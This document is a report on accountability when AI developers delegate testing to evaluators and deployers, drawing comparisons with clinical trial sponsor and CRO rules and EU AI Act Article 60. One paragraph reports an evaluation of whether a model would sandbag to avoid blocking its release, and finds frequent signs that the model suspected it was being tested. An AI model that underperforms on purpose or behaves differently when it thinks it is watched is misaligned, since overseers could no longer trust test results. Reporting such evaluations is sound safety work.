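# Accountability when AI developers leave testing to the organisations that deploy their systems

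## The parties in AI testing and in clinical trials

In delegated testing, an organisation other than the AI developer carries out tests that bear on the developer's safety claims. The developer builds the AI model or system. The tester may be an evaluator, which is an outside body that does not use the system in its own work, or a deployer, which is an organisation that does, such as a hospital, bank or public agency. Developers of the most capable models now rely on both, and they also sell to customers on terms that leave much of the checking to the buyer. When a system then causes harm that a test should have caught, it can be hard to tell who had to run the test and who had to act on the result, let alone who should pay for the harm. Drug companies have handed trial work to outside firms under written rules for decades, so clinical trials are the obvious place to look for a worked-out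 division of duties.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, takes its two main roles from the EU AI Act. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. Neither role fits an evaluator well. Under the study's coding rules, a red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) who tests a product already on the market is a deployer, even if they use the product only for testing.

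### Why developers need others to test

*Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, states that developers cannot identify every risk before deployment, that deployers may retrain a model in ways that make it safer or more dangerous, and that people use systems in ways nobody intended. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know their models' failure modes but not how anyone will use them, while deployers, who are often smaller and less technically capable, customise the models for the settings where harm occurs.

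Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a tool that checks a clinician's notes during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red response. The clinician must view a red response before continuing. Penda had audited 100 outputs from real patient encounters and found none harmful, but other problems appeared after a randomly chosen half of its clinicians started using a new version in early 2025. The tool triggered inconsistently and raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda's clinicians do not routinely take. Clinicians also often ignored red alerts because they did not know how important these were.

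That last problem was large. During the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate as colleagues without it, for whom the researchers worked out which alerts would have appeared. After Penda began coaching its staff, the rate fell to 20%. Tests on stored patient records could not have revealed this problem, because it arose from how busy clinicians responded to the alerts.

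Laboratory results also apply only to the exact model version, instructions, tools and settings that the tester used. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In simulated hacking exercises, the institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and performance improved by up to 59%. A deployer with a bigger token budget or better tools may therefore be running a considerably more capable system than the one tested.

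Models may also recognise a test. Apollo Research, an evaluator, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that in 52% of those samples, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being evaluated, against 0% of comparison samples. Good behaviour when a model suspects a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in actual use, though the figures do not show how much weaker.

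Outside testing does not excuse a developer from doing its own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments complement internal safety processes and do not replace them. Outside assessors add independence and expertise and, for highly specialised or classified subjects, sometimes data that the developer does not have.

### Three forms of delegated testing

The most formal arrangement is a contract with an evaluator. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company works with bodies such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, a security firm involved in incidents during outsourced tests in 2026. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to test early versions of the model for risks including long autonomous work, deception and cyberattacks. Some tested versions without the usual safeguards, and several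 could read the model's reasoning. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers all of them compensation, though some decline it, and the compensation never depends on the result. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, the evaluator is called the "Supplier" and must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing its research.

In a pilot, the deployer does the testing. Penda's first study covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI helped fund the study, advised on the tool's further development and analysed the results with Penda. The ethics committee of AMREF Health Africa and Kenyan health authorities approved the project.

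*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a follow-up by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics. Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes and treatment plans, but their patients' health was not measurably better over two weeks. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the others, which was not a significant difference. The two studies used different releases of GPT-4o (August 2024 and May 2025), so they tested different configurations, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that performance is tied to the model version.

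Early-access programmes are a looser version of the pilot. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, to find security flaws in software. Within weeks each organisation was using it on a large scale, and they shared information and best practices with one another.

Developers' terms also give ordinary customers responsibility for testing and oversight. Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct (version 2.0, April 2025) requires customers to ensure that applications built on the company's AI services are "tested thoroughly, continuously". OpenAI's *Service terms* (November 2026 version) offer beta and early-access services "as-is" for testing and evaluation, and exclude them from any indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses from legal claims). Under the same terms, healthcare customers should always verify the product's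 output, and people who use OpenAI's agentic features, which take actions on a user's behalf, must provide oversight that fits the task and its possible consequences. OpenAI's business terms make the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether outputs are accurate and appropriate for its use.

All of these relationships rest on a contract, but the contract normally covers testing only where there is an evaluator or a pilot. Penda and OpenAI had an arrangement about funding the study and analysing its results. An evaluator has a defined piece of work and rules for publishing it. The Microsoft and OpenAI terms contain no test plan or pass mark and do not require customers to send back their test results, although Microsoft does ask for reports of abuse. The label "early access" does not show whether a contract covers testing, because it can describe either an organised programme with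 partners or a feature that a customer switches on under the standard terms.

### One drug trial from plan to report

Suppose a company wants to sell a new drug for high blood pressure. Its trial will follow good clinical practice, the international standard for trials with human participants. The current text of the standard is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). The company is the sponsor, which means it takes responsibility for starting, managing or financing the trial. It writes a protocol, a plan that states the scientific objectives, which patients may join, how the researchers will assess safety and when a participant must stop.

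A sponsor that lacks the staff to run a trial in twenty hospitals, for example, may hire a contract research organisation (CRO) to monitor the hospitals and manage the data. The sponsor keeps overall responsibility for the activities it transfers, and their agreement should define who does what. The sponsor also selects an investigator at each hospital, the clinician who conducts the trial there and is responsible for the participants' safety. Investigators must show that their education, training and experience qualify them, and they must be familiar with the sponsor's written information about the drug.

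Before any participant takes the drug, an ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) examines the protocol, the consent forms and the investigator's qualifications. The guideline recommends at least five members, including one whose main interest is outside medical science and one with no tie to the hospital. Only members independent of both the investigator and the sponsor should vote. No participant may enrol until the committee has given documented approval. The regulator is also involved at this stage. In the United States, the sponsor applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug on people.

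At every step of a clinical trial, a named party is responsible for the work and another party can check it. The investigator obtains each participant's informed consent, gives the drug and keeps the records. If a participant has a serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, the ethics committee must hear of it promptly. Nobody may change the protocol without the committee's approval, except to remove an immediate hazard or make a purely administrative change. When the trial ends, the sponsor reports the results and posts them publicly, and both sponsor and investigator keep the essential records where the regulator can examine them.

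### Matching the parties

The developer's role is roughly that of the sponsor, because it wants to show that its product is safe and decides which outside testers to bring in. An evaluator resembles a CRO in that both are specialist firms that work under contract, see confidential material and have no patients or customers of their own in the test. However, a CRO in the United States can agree in writing to take over the sponsor's legal duties, and the FDA can then hold it to them. The evaluator clauses that OpenAI published cover confidentiality and publication, and transfer no such duties.

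A deployer resembles a trial site in that it has its own staff and routines, and a failure there could hurt real people. But a drug company typically pays hospitals to run its trials, whereas a deployer typically pays the developer for the system it is testing, and may have risked money and reputation on that system working. Penda fits this pattern only in part, because OpenAI helped to fund the study. Penda had also built AI Consult itself, so under the EU definitions it would count as both provider and deployer of the tool, with OpenAI as supplier of the underlying model. Such double roles are common in AI, but a hospital that tests a company's pill does not have one.

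The ethics committee and the regulator are harder to match to parties in AI testing. Penda's study was scrutinised by both, most likely because it was medical research. A bank that tried the same model on loan applications would not ordinarily need an ethics committee's approval.

Clinical trials have no counterpart to the customer that accepts an AI developer's terms of use and must then do its own testing. The closest is perhaps a doctor who prescribes an approved drug and watches how the patient responds. But by then the sponsor has run the trials and a regulator has read the results, and drug companies do not require each doctor to establish the drug's safety as a condition of sale.

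### Responsibility, answerability and liability

"Responsible" can mean at least three things, and delegating testing splits them between different parties. Responsibility for a task means having the job of doing it. Answerability for a result means having to explain and justify it to someone entitled to ask. Legal liability means that a court or regulator can impose consequences such as damages or a fine. Full accountability requires more than an explanation. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge, and the actor may face consequences.

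An organisation can hand a task to another firm and still be accountable for the result. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue this in *Redrawing the AI Map* for AI agents that pass work between companies. Another firm may carry out the task, but evidence, review and sign-off often remain with the organisation that has to defend the output. Their paper explains this pattern with a theory and worked illustrations, but doesn't measure how common it is. The same logic applies in drug trials. If a contract research organisation (CRO) botches the data work it was given, the sponsor still has to explain the data to the regulator.

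Liability can fall on yet another party. In *Kernke v. Menninger Clinic*, a US case, a patient in a trial of an experimental antipsychotic left the clinic and died of exposure. The plaintiffs argued that Aventis, the sponsor, had a duty to supervise him. The court ruled for Aventis because supervising patients was the clinic's job as investigator. Assigning responsibilities does not always create liability, however. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on a brief in which the American Medical Association assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations. The brief may influence hospitals and even courts, but the association has no power to make a developer pay damages.

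An accountability gap is a duty that each party believes another holds, or that its holder cannot perform. The first kind can easily arise when a developer updates the model behind a hospital's tool and assumes that the hospital will test it again, while the hospital assumes that the developer already has. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a healthcare safety nonprofit, urged hospitals buying AI devices to settle how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. His advice suggests that purchase contracts do not always cover these points.

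The second kind is harder to spot because the duty has formally been assigned to someone. There are decent reasons for giving duties to deployers. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told NTIA that operators make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end-users, and that this can fail when the responsible party lacks practical control. For example, a deployer may be too small to detect rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which even modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients to detect, over ten times as many as they enrolled. A small clinic told to test thoroughly could do so in good faith and still have almost no chance of finding such a harm.

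Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable, because no party could both give the answers and bear the consequences. That may be true of an autonomous agent whose operator nobody can identify. The hospital with the updated model is in a much better position, because it could retest the model if the developer gave notice of the change and the hospital had kept a set of its own cases to run.

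## What a drug trial sponsor may hand over and what it must keep

A sponsor that hires a contract research organisation (CRO) can hand over the work alone, or the work together with the legal duty to do it. US drug regulations allow the sponsor to transfer the duty, but under the international good clinical practice guideline, ICH E6, ultimate responsibility for the trial stays with the sponsor. A company that wants regulators in both the United States and Europe to accept its results has to work with both sets of rules.

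### The US transfer rule

The US rule on transfers, 21 CFR 312.52, is two paragraphs long. It is in Part 312, the regulations on testing new drugs in people, which eCFR publishes in their current form as *Investigational New Drug Application* (2026). The FDA issued the rule in 1987 and has not amended it since.

Part 312 requires the sponsor to select qualified investigators, supply the information they need and ensure proper monitoring of the trial. The sponsor may ship the drug only to investigators who are taking part. If it discovers that an investigator is departing from the plan or breaking the regulations, it must promptly either secure compliance or stop shipping the drug to that investigator and end their part in the trial. It must keep every investigator informed of newly observed side effects. If it decides that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk to participants,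 it must stop the affected studies within five working days.

The first paragraph of 312.52 allows the sponsor to transfer responsibility for any or all of these duties to a CRO, as long as it describes the transfer in writing. The document must describe each duty the CRO is taking on, unless the sponsor is transferring all of them, in which case a general statement saying so is enough. Any duty the document does not cover remains with the sponsor.

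Under the second paragraph, a CRO must comply with the regulations that apply to each duty it has accepted, and if it fails, it faces "the same regulatory action as a sponsor". References to the sponsor in Part 312 apply to the CRO to the extent that it has assumed the sponsor's duties. A CRO that has accepted monitoring therefore can't defend itself to the FDA by arguing that it owed the monitoring visits only to its client.

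Part 312 defines a CRO as an independent contractor "with the sponsor" that assumes at least one of the sponsor's obligations, such as designing the protocol, monitoring the trial or evaluating reports. A laboratory that analyses blood samples for a fee may do crucial work without accepting any of those obligations. It is then not a CRO, and the transfer rule gives the FDA no authority over it, even if it makes a serious mistake.

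The sponsor also cannot transfer the investigator's duties, such as obtaining informed consent, to a CRO, because those duties were never the sponsor's.

The FDA should know about a transfer before the trial starts. The 1987 text of the application rules, in FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, requires a sponsor that has transferred duties to give the agency the CRO's name and address, identify the study and list the duties transferred. If the sponsor has transferred all of them, a general statement can replace the list, as in 312.52.

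### How ICH E6 came to widen the sponsor's responsibility

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry. Section 5.2 of the 2016 version of its guideline, which the FDA published as *E6(R2) Good Clinical Practice* (2018), is close to the US rule in several respects. A sponsor may transfer any or all of its trial-related duties and functions to a contract research organisation (CRO). It should specify the transferred duties and functions in writing, and it keeps any it has not transferred. The guideline's references to the sponsor also apply to the CRO to the extent that the CRO has taken over the sponsor's duties.

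But section 5.2, unlike 312.52, also provides that the sponsor always keeps ultimate responsibility for the quality and integrity of the trial data, however much it transfers. The 2016 revision added that the sponsor should ensure oversight of any duties others carry out on its behalf, including those its CRO subcontracts.

ICH's regulatory members endorsed the next version, E6(R3), in January 2025, and it took effect in the European Union that July. The division of roles is now covered by a separate principle, Principle 10. Lisbeth Bregnhøj of the Danish Medicines Agency, a member of the group that drafted the guideline, compares the two versions and shows that no earlier principle corresponded to it (Bregnhøj, in *Data Governance*). Under Principle 10, sponsors and investigators keep overall responsibility for whatever they hand to others and should maintain appropriate oversight. A sponsor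 may, however, depart from the detailed provisions in the guideline's annexes if it can justify another approach that achieves the purpose of the principles.

The responsibility a sponsor keeps also became broader. In section 5.2 of E6(R2), it covered the trial data. In the current text from the European Medicines Agency, it covers the reliability of the data and the rights, safety and well-being of participants. If a CRO's mistake injures a patient but leaves the results intact, the new wording clearly makes the sponsor ultimately responsible for the injury. Section 5.2 alone would not have done so, although other parts of the old guideline dealt with safety.

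E6(R3) mostly replaces the term "CRO" with "service provider", meaning any person or organisation whose services a sponsor or investigator uses for trial-related activities. *ICH-GCP E6(R3) Service Provider Changes*, a summary from the compliance office of the University of California, San Francisco, gives central laboratories, data management vendors and suppliers of electronic systems as examples. The laboratory that might fall outside the US definition of a CRO is therefore clearly a service provider under E6(R3).

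ACRP's *ICH E6R2 to ICH E6R3 Comparison* (2025) records a related change in the glossary, which drops "contract" and adds "agreement". E6(R2) defined a contract as written, dated and signed. E6(R3) defines an agreement more loosely, as a document or set of documents that describes the arrangements between the parties. It may be a contract, and the trial protocol may serve as its basis. The sponsor should have the agreement in place before the work begins and update it when the transferred activities change significantly.

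The new section on agreements has no equivalent of the old clause under which references to the sponsor also applied to the CRO. Instead, a service provider should run appropriate quality management and report to the sponsor any incident that might affect participants' safety or the results. E6(R2) partly treated a CRO as the sponsor, while E6(R3) seems to treat it more like a supplier that reports to the sponsor. National law can still make the provider directly answerable, as the US rule does.

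A sponsor needs to see a provider's work to supervise it, and several provisions address this. The sponsor should assess whether a provider is suitable before choosing it, and have access to relevant information such as the provider's operating procedures and performance figures. Its agreements should permit monitoring, audits and regulatory inspections, with direct access to original records and the provider's facilities.

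The sponsor's supervision should match the complexity and risks of the trial. The sponsor can rely on a provider's ordinary quality processes, even if they were not designed for clinical trials, provided they suit the purpose. Under E6(R3), the sponsor should also ensure oversight of "important" transferred activities, including subcontracted ones, whereas E6(R2) referred to any duty carried out on the sponsor's behalf. The sponsor therefore does not have to audit every courier, but somebody has to decide which activities are important, and a mistake could leave a risky task with little supervision.

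### Data and services outside the sponsor's control

Annex 2 of E6(R3), which the European Medicines Agency published in July 2026, extends these ideas to trials that take place partly in patients' homes or draw on records from ordinary medical care. Hospitals, insurers or disease registries may own such records, and the sponsor usually had no say in how they were collected. Under the annex, the sponsor is still ultimately responsible for ensuring that the data are relevant and reliable enough for the trial. The annex takes effect in the European Union on 15 January 2027.

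To meet that responsibility, the sponsor should be able to obtain data on individual patients and, where necessary, the original medical records. How much access it needs depends on how much the trial relies on the data. If the main result depends on hospital records of heart attacks, the sponsor may have to check patients' charts to confirm that the heart attacks occurred, as well as assessing the hospital's record system. If the owner of the records won't allow access to the charts, the sponsor should consult the regulator. For a minor exploratory question, checking the record system as a whole may be enough.

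The annex also covers services that the sponsor arranges but the investigator is responsible for, such as home nursing visits to participants. The sponsor should ensure that the nursing company is suitable, but the investigator can still decide whether it is appropriate and has to oversee its work. The investigator, not the sponsor, remains responsible for the participants' medical care, even though the sponsor hires and pays the nurses.

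European regulators also expect sponsors to be able to prove that they supervised the work they delegated, which a contract alone would not show. Pink Sheet's *EMA Updates GCP Guide On Sponsors’ Responsibilities For Overseeing Contracted Tasks* reports that the European Medicines Agency has set out the documents and processes a sponsor should have in place to show that it oversees the activities it delegates under a written agreement.

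### How the US and ICH rules fit together

A sponsor can satisfy both sets of rules by listing each duty it is transferring, having the CRO accept the list, and then supervising the CRO and keeping the evidence. Both sets of rules also give the sponsor any duty that the list leaves out. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sponsors and CROs both have key role in quality; FDA*, FDA official Ann Meeker O'Connell said that the sponsor retains anything it has not specifically described in writing, and that sponsors keep ultimate responsibility for the quality and integrity of the data submitted to the agency.

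It is less clear whether the sponsor is still legally bound by a duty it has transferred. On one reading of 312.52, the CRO replaces the sponsor. The rule allows the sponsor to "transfer responsibility", and the provision that unlisted duties do not transfer would have little point if the sponsor kept every listed duty as well. On the other reading, both are bound and the FDA can pursue either. No sentence in 312.52 expressly releases the sponsor. The old ICH clause was clearer because it said references to the sponsor "also" applied to the CRO, and the US rule lacks that word. Meeker O'Connell's remark doesn't fully settle the matter, since a sponsor could be responsible for the data it submits without breaching a monitoring duty that now belongs to the CRO.

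The rules also differ on whether the sponsor must supervise the CRO. Part 312 requires the sponsor to ensure proper monitoring of the trial, but the sponsor may transfer this duty, and 312.52 adds no separate duty to supervise the CRO. A sponsor could transfer all its duties in a single sentence and, as far as 312.52 goes, have no obligation to check the CRO's work. Under ICH E6 it would still have to oversee the CRO, and a single sentence would probably not satisfy Principle 10, which calls for agreements that clearly define each party's role. AI developers' terms of use that leave testing to the customer are about as broad as a blanket transfer, but they lack the detailed set of duties that Part 312 supplies.

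In the United States, a CRO's liability for the duties it accepts is binding law, but the sponsor's duty to supervise the CRO rests largely on guidance. The FDA's edition of E6(R2) binds neither the agency nor the public, and the agency says that "should" in its guidance means recommended but not required. The United Kingdom has gone further. The government's guidance *Clinical trials for medicines* explains how UK legislation implements and enforces the E6(R3) principles, including Principle 10, under amended regulations that took full effect on 28 April 2026.

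### Three ways a transfer can fail

Suppose the company testing the blood pressure drug in twenty hospitals has transferred monitoring to a CRO in a document that lists the duty. The CRO skips its visits to three hospitals, and one of them gives patients twice the planned dose for two months. The FDA can act against the CRO as it could against a sponsor that had failed to monitor. Whether it can also act against the company for the missed visits depends on which reading of 312.52 is correct.

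ICH E6 is clearer about the company, which remains responsible for the patients' safety and the reliability of that hospital's data, and should have chosen a suitable CRO and supervised it. A simple count of completed visits would probably have revealed the problem early. The investigator who gave the wrong dose is separately accountable, because following the protocol was the investigator's own duty.

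The written list of duties may be incomplete. If it covers monitoring visits but not the duty to stop shipments to a hospital that breaks the protocol, the CRO could discover the double dose but have no authority to cut off the supply, and would have to tell the company and wait for it to act.

An omission like that can also go unnoticed by both sides. Suppose the document covers collecting side-effect reports but does not mention keeping investigators informed of new risks. Patients at one hospital begin to faint. The company assumes the CRO will warn the other nineteen hospitals, the CRO assumes the company will, and no warning goes out. Under both sets of rules this is the company's failure, because it never transferred the duty. The FDA could not use 312.52 to penalise the CRO, but under E6(R3) the CRO should at least have reported the fainting to the company.

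This default would also settle the earlier example, in which the hospital and the AI developer each expect the other to retest an updated model. If retesting began as the developer's duty and the hospital had not accepted it in writing, the developer would have to do it. But a default rule mainly helps to decide afterwards who was at fault, and the other nineteen hospitals would still have had no warning. Meeker O'Connell identified unclear transfers and limited real-time oversight of the CRO as sources of trouble for sponsors. In this example, either a clearer document or closer supervision might have prevented the failure.

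E6(R3) recommends that joint sponsors document who is responsible for what. Any responsibility they don't assign belongs to all of them, so none could use a gap in the agreement as a defence.

In the third case, the CRO has accepted the duty to review safety data and hires a smaller firm to process laboratory results. The firm's software loses the abnormal readings from two hospitals, so the CRO's doctors never see them. The smaller firm's contract is with the CRO, not the sponsor, so the firm doesn't meet the US definition of a CRO. The FDA can still hold the CRO to the duty it accepted. But 312.52 doesn't cover whether a CRO may subcontract work or must tell the sponsor when it does.

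Under ICH E6, the company should have overseen the smaller firm too. Bregnhøj's slides include a provision that the sponsor should ensure service providers can report system defects to it, and the smaller firm needed a way to do so. The company can supervise only the subcontractors it knows about, so its agreement with the CRO needs to require the CRO to name its subcontractors. The CRO also needs to obtain from them the same rights of access that the company has obtained from the CRO.

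### Whether the legal duty should move with the work

The main argument for moving the legal duty is that the firm doing the work controls whether it gets done. A CRO's staff decide whether to visit a hospital and how carefully to read the charts. If the regulator could pursue only the sponsor, a careless CRO would risk only losing a client or paying damages under its contract, and a sponsor halfway through a trial may be reluctant to sue the firm running it. Some sponsors are small companies that hired a CRO because they had no monitors of their own, so they may struggle to notice bad monitoring. Direct liability lets the regulator pursue the CRO for its mistakes whether or not the sponsor noticed them.

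The counterargument is that a CRO has only partial control. The sponsor sets the budget and the timetable, and often decides whether to keep shipping the drug. A CRO with money for two visits a year cannot make the six that a risky hospital needs, even if the written transfer makes it responsible for adequate monitoring. If a transfer also released the sponsor, a company could underfund the work and leave its contractor with the legal consequences. That is a good reason to keep the sponsor liable, but it does not justify releasing the CRO from liability for work it could have done properly.

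People who favour keeping responsibility with the sponsor can point out that it started the trial, chose the CRO and stands to profit if the drug succeeds. It may also be the only organisation that receives information from every hospital and provider. That matters more as the number of providers grows, because each of a dozen providers could complete its own listed task while nobody noticed a danger that shows up only in their combined data. Someone has to be responsible for the whole trial, and a laboratory or software supplier can hardly take that on.

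However, a sponsor can be responsible for work it does not understand. A small company may file the CRO's reports without being able to tell whether the monitoring was any good. That would be an accountability gap even though the sponsor holds the duty. Repeating all the CRO's work would close the gap but remove much of the reason for hiring one. E6(R3) deals with this through proportionate oversight, which is sensible but relies on the sponsor to judge where the risks are. "Ultimate responsibility" is also vague, and the guideline sets no penalty for failing to meet it. The consequences depend on national law and on whether a regulator is willing to act.

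The two positions conflict only if a legal duty can belong to only one party at a time. A regulator can hold the CRO responsible for the tasks it accepted and the sponsor responsible for choosing the CRO well, supervising it and answering for the trial as a whole. The US rule provides the first part and ICH E6 the second. Combining them costs more because the sponsor has to keep enough expertise to judge work it no longer does, and the expense will burden small sponsors most. But without that expertise, a sponsor has little way of knowing whether the CRO has done the job.

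## What AI laws and contracts assign to developers and deployers

The closest AI counterpart to the drug trial rules is Article 60 of the EU AI Act, which sets conditions for testing a high-risk AI system on real people before it goes on sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) widened Article 60 and rewrote several related articles. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 60 began to apply on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*.

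The Act can treat a system as high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and Annex I lists the EU safety laws covering such products. For example, a developer (a "provider" in the Act) might want to try a tool that ranks job applicants at a bank and counts as high-risk under Annex III.

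### The conditions for a real-world test

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* quotes the definition of real-world testing, which is temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The developer may run the test alone or with one or more deployers. The test does not count as putting the system on the market if it meets all the conditions.

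The developer must write a testing plan that covers the objectives, method, people and places involved, duration and monitoring, and submit it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act's rules on AI systems. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. Article 60 requires no ethical review beyond what other laws already require. The bank's test could therefore begin without comment from an ethics committee or, in some countries, from any official.

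The developer must also register the test in an EU database. The entry must name both the developer and the deployers, according to compliance-ai-h.pages.dev's *Annex IX*. For police, migration and border systems, the entry goes into a section the public cannot see.

A test may last up to six months. The developer can extend it by up to six more without fresh approval if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. A year is long enough to find out whether recruiters ignore the rankings, but it may be too short to learn whether the tool picks people who do well in the job.

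Job applicants must give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being penalised, and can ask for their personal data to be deleted. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would make the test impossible, but then neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people involved. The bank must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations, for example by reconsidering an applicant the tool ranked last.

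Article 60 does not specify who obtains the applicants' consent. In a drug trial, the investigator obtains it. Here the bank deals with the applicants, but the developer may run the test only if they have consented. Article 60 requires the two organisations to have an agreement specifying their roles and responsibilities, and they have to decide there who obtains consent. Recital 141, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this as a written agreement. Before the bank decides whether to take part, the developer must give it the instructions for use and all information relevant to that decision.

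Unlike the US drug rules on transferring obligations, Article 60 has no procedure for the bank to take over the developer's duties and answer to the authority in its place. It also has no general rule for tasks that the agreement omits. The developer is legally responsible for the plan, the registration and the reports to the authority, even if the agreement doesn't mention them. But no rule determines who must train the recruiters or compare the rankings with the bank's past hiring decisions if the agreement leaves those tasks out.

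Both organisations must oversee the test, through people with suitable qualifications and the capacity, training and authority to do it. Shared oversight makes sense because the developer understands the model and the bank understands hiring. But sharing also makes it easy for each to rely on the other, as the sponsor and the CRO did in the example of the unreported fainting. An agreement that only repeats the words "both parties shall oversee the test" would not solve that problem.

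### Stopping the test and paying for damage

The developer must report any serious incident and either reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test until it has done so. If it does neither, it must end the test. It also needs a procedure for recalling the system promptly. Article 60 does not expressly give the bank a right to stop the test, although the bank's staff must be able to disregard the tool's recommendations. A bank that wants the right to switch the tool off should have it written into the agreement.

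The authority can also demand information from the developer and make unannounced inspections, on site or remotely. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 76*, the authority can suspend or end a test, or require the developer and the deployer to change any part of it. It may act when it learns of a serious incident or has other grounds to think that the conditions are not being met. Any third party can supply this information, so an applicant or a worried recruiter could prompt the authority to act. The authority must give its reasons and explain how the developer can challenge the decision.

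Paragraph 9 of Article 60 makes the developer "liable under applicable Union and national liability law" for damage caused during its testing. This is clearer than anything in the US transfer rule, which deals with regulatory action, not compensation. In the Menninger Clinic case, the sponsor avoided liability because supervising the patient was the clinic's job. A developer testing under Article 60 might find that argument harder to make, since paragraph 9 has no exception for tasks the developer left to a deployer. However, the paragraph relies on existing liability law and sets no standard of fault or proof of its own, so someone who missed out on a job would still need a claim that the law recognises. The paragraph also does not protect the bank from being sued separately.

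Article 60 addresses developers and deployers, not outside evaluators. If the developer hires a specialist firm to run the test at the bank, the developer keeps its duties, and their contract sets what the firm owes the developer. The authority could stop the test, but Article 60 gives it no direct power over the firm comparable to the FDA's power over a contract research organisation.

The Act regulates one kind of outside assessor, the notified body, which checks whether certain systems meet the legal requirements before sale. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, the European Commission will entrust these checks to notified bodies for systems that its AI Office supervises. The developer pays, but the Commission can immediately withdraw the work from a body that does it badly. Among the Annex III uses, however, only biometric systems currently need a notified body, so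 the applicant-ranking tool does not need one.

### Products covered by other safety laws

Article 60 originally covered only the uses in Annex III. The Omnibus extended it to products under Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices. Existing rules on testing such products still apply, so a hospital trying out an AI diagnostic device may have to satisfy both the AI Act and medical device law.

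Section B of Annex I to the AI Act lists laws on products such as aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery. Most of the Act does not apply directly to these products. The new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in them. A state that permits such tests must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The framework must require the developer and the relevant authority to agree on a plan, and silence does not count as agreement.

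*Art. 60a AI Act*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, keeps most of Article 60's protections, including consent, the agreement with the deployer, qualified oversight and the developer's liability. It omits registration in the EU database and the requirement that outputs be reversible. Omitting reversibility is understandable because a cut made by a machine cannot be undone, but the lack of registration is harder to justify. Without a public entry, outsiders may not know which companies are responsible for a test. The frameworks must include "effective governance and accountability arrangements", which could cover a public register but does not require one.

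### What Article 60 does not cover, and when the other duties begin

A developer can test in a laboratory without following Article 60. The Act excludes research and testing before a product goes on the market, but this exclusion doesn't cover real-world testing, according to the text in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws. Article 60 also doesn't cover systems that are not high-risk, such as many ordinary chatbots and writing tools. It applies only to tests before sale or first use, so once the bank has bought the finished tool, its own trial among its recruiters isn't covered.

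Another route is the regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision. Member states have until August 2027 to set one up. Authorities supervise real-world tests more closely in a sandbox than outside one, but they may waive the time limit and the specific condition on protecting people who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

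The Omnibus delayed the main duties for high-risk systems without delaying the testing rules.

| Provision | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 60 | Tests of Annex III uses and Annex I, Section A products | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 60a | Tests of Annex I, Section B products, where a member state allows them | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 76 | Supervision of both kinds of test | 2 August 2026 |
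| Articles 25 and 26 | Duties along the supply chain and of deployers, for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 25 and 26 | The same duties, for Annex I, Section A products | 2 August 2028 |

This order means that, until December 2027, a developer that tries the applicant-ranking tool at the bank before selling it has to meet Article 60's conditions, while one that sells it without a trial does not yet have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Data protection and employment law still apply to that sale. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are also delayed, as the dates in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act* confirm, so one could argue that Article 60 does not yet cover any system. But that reading would make Article 60's August 2026 date pointless.

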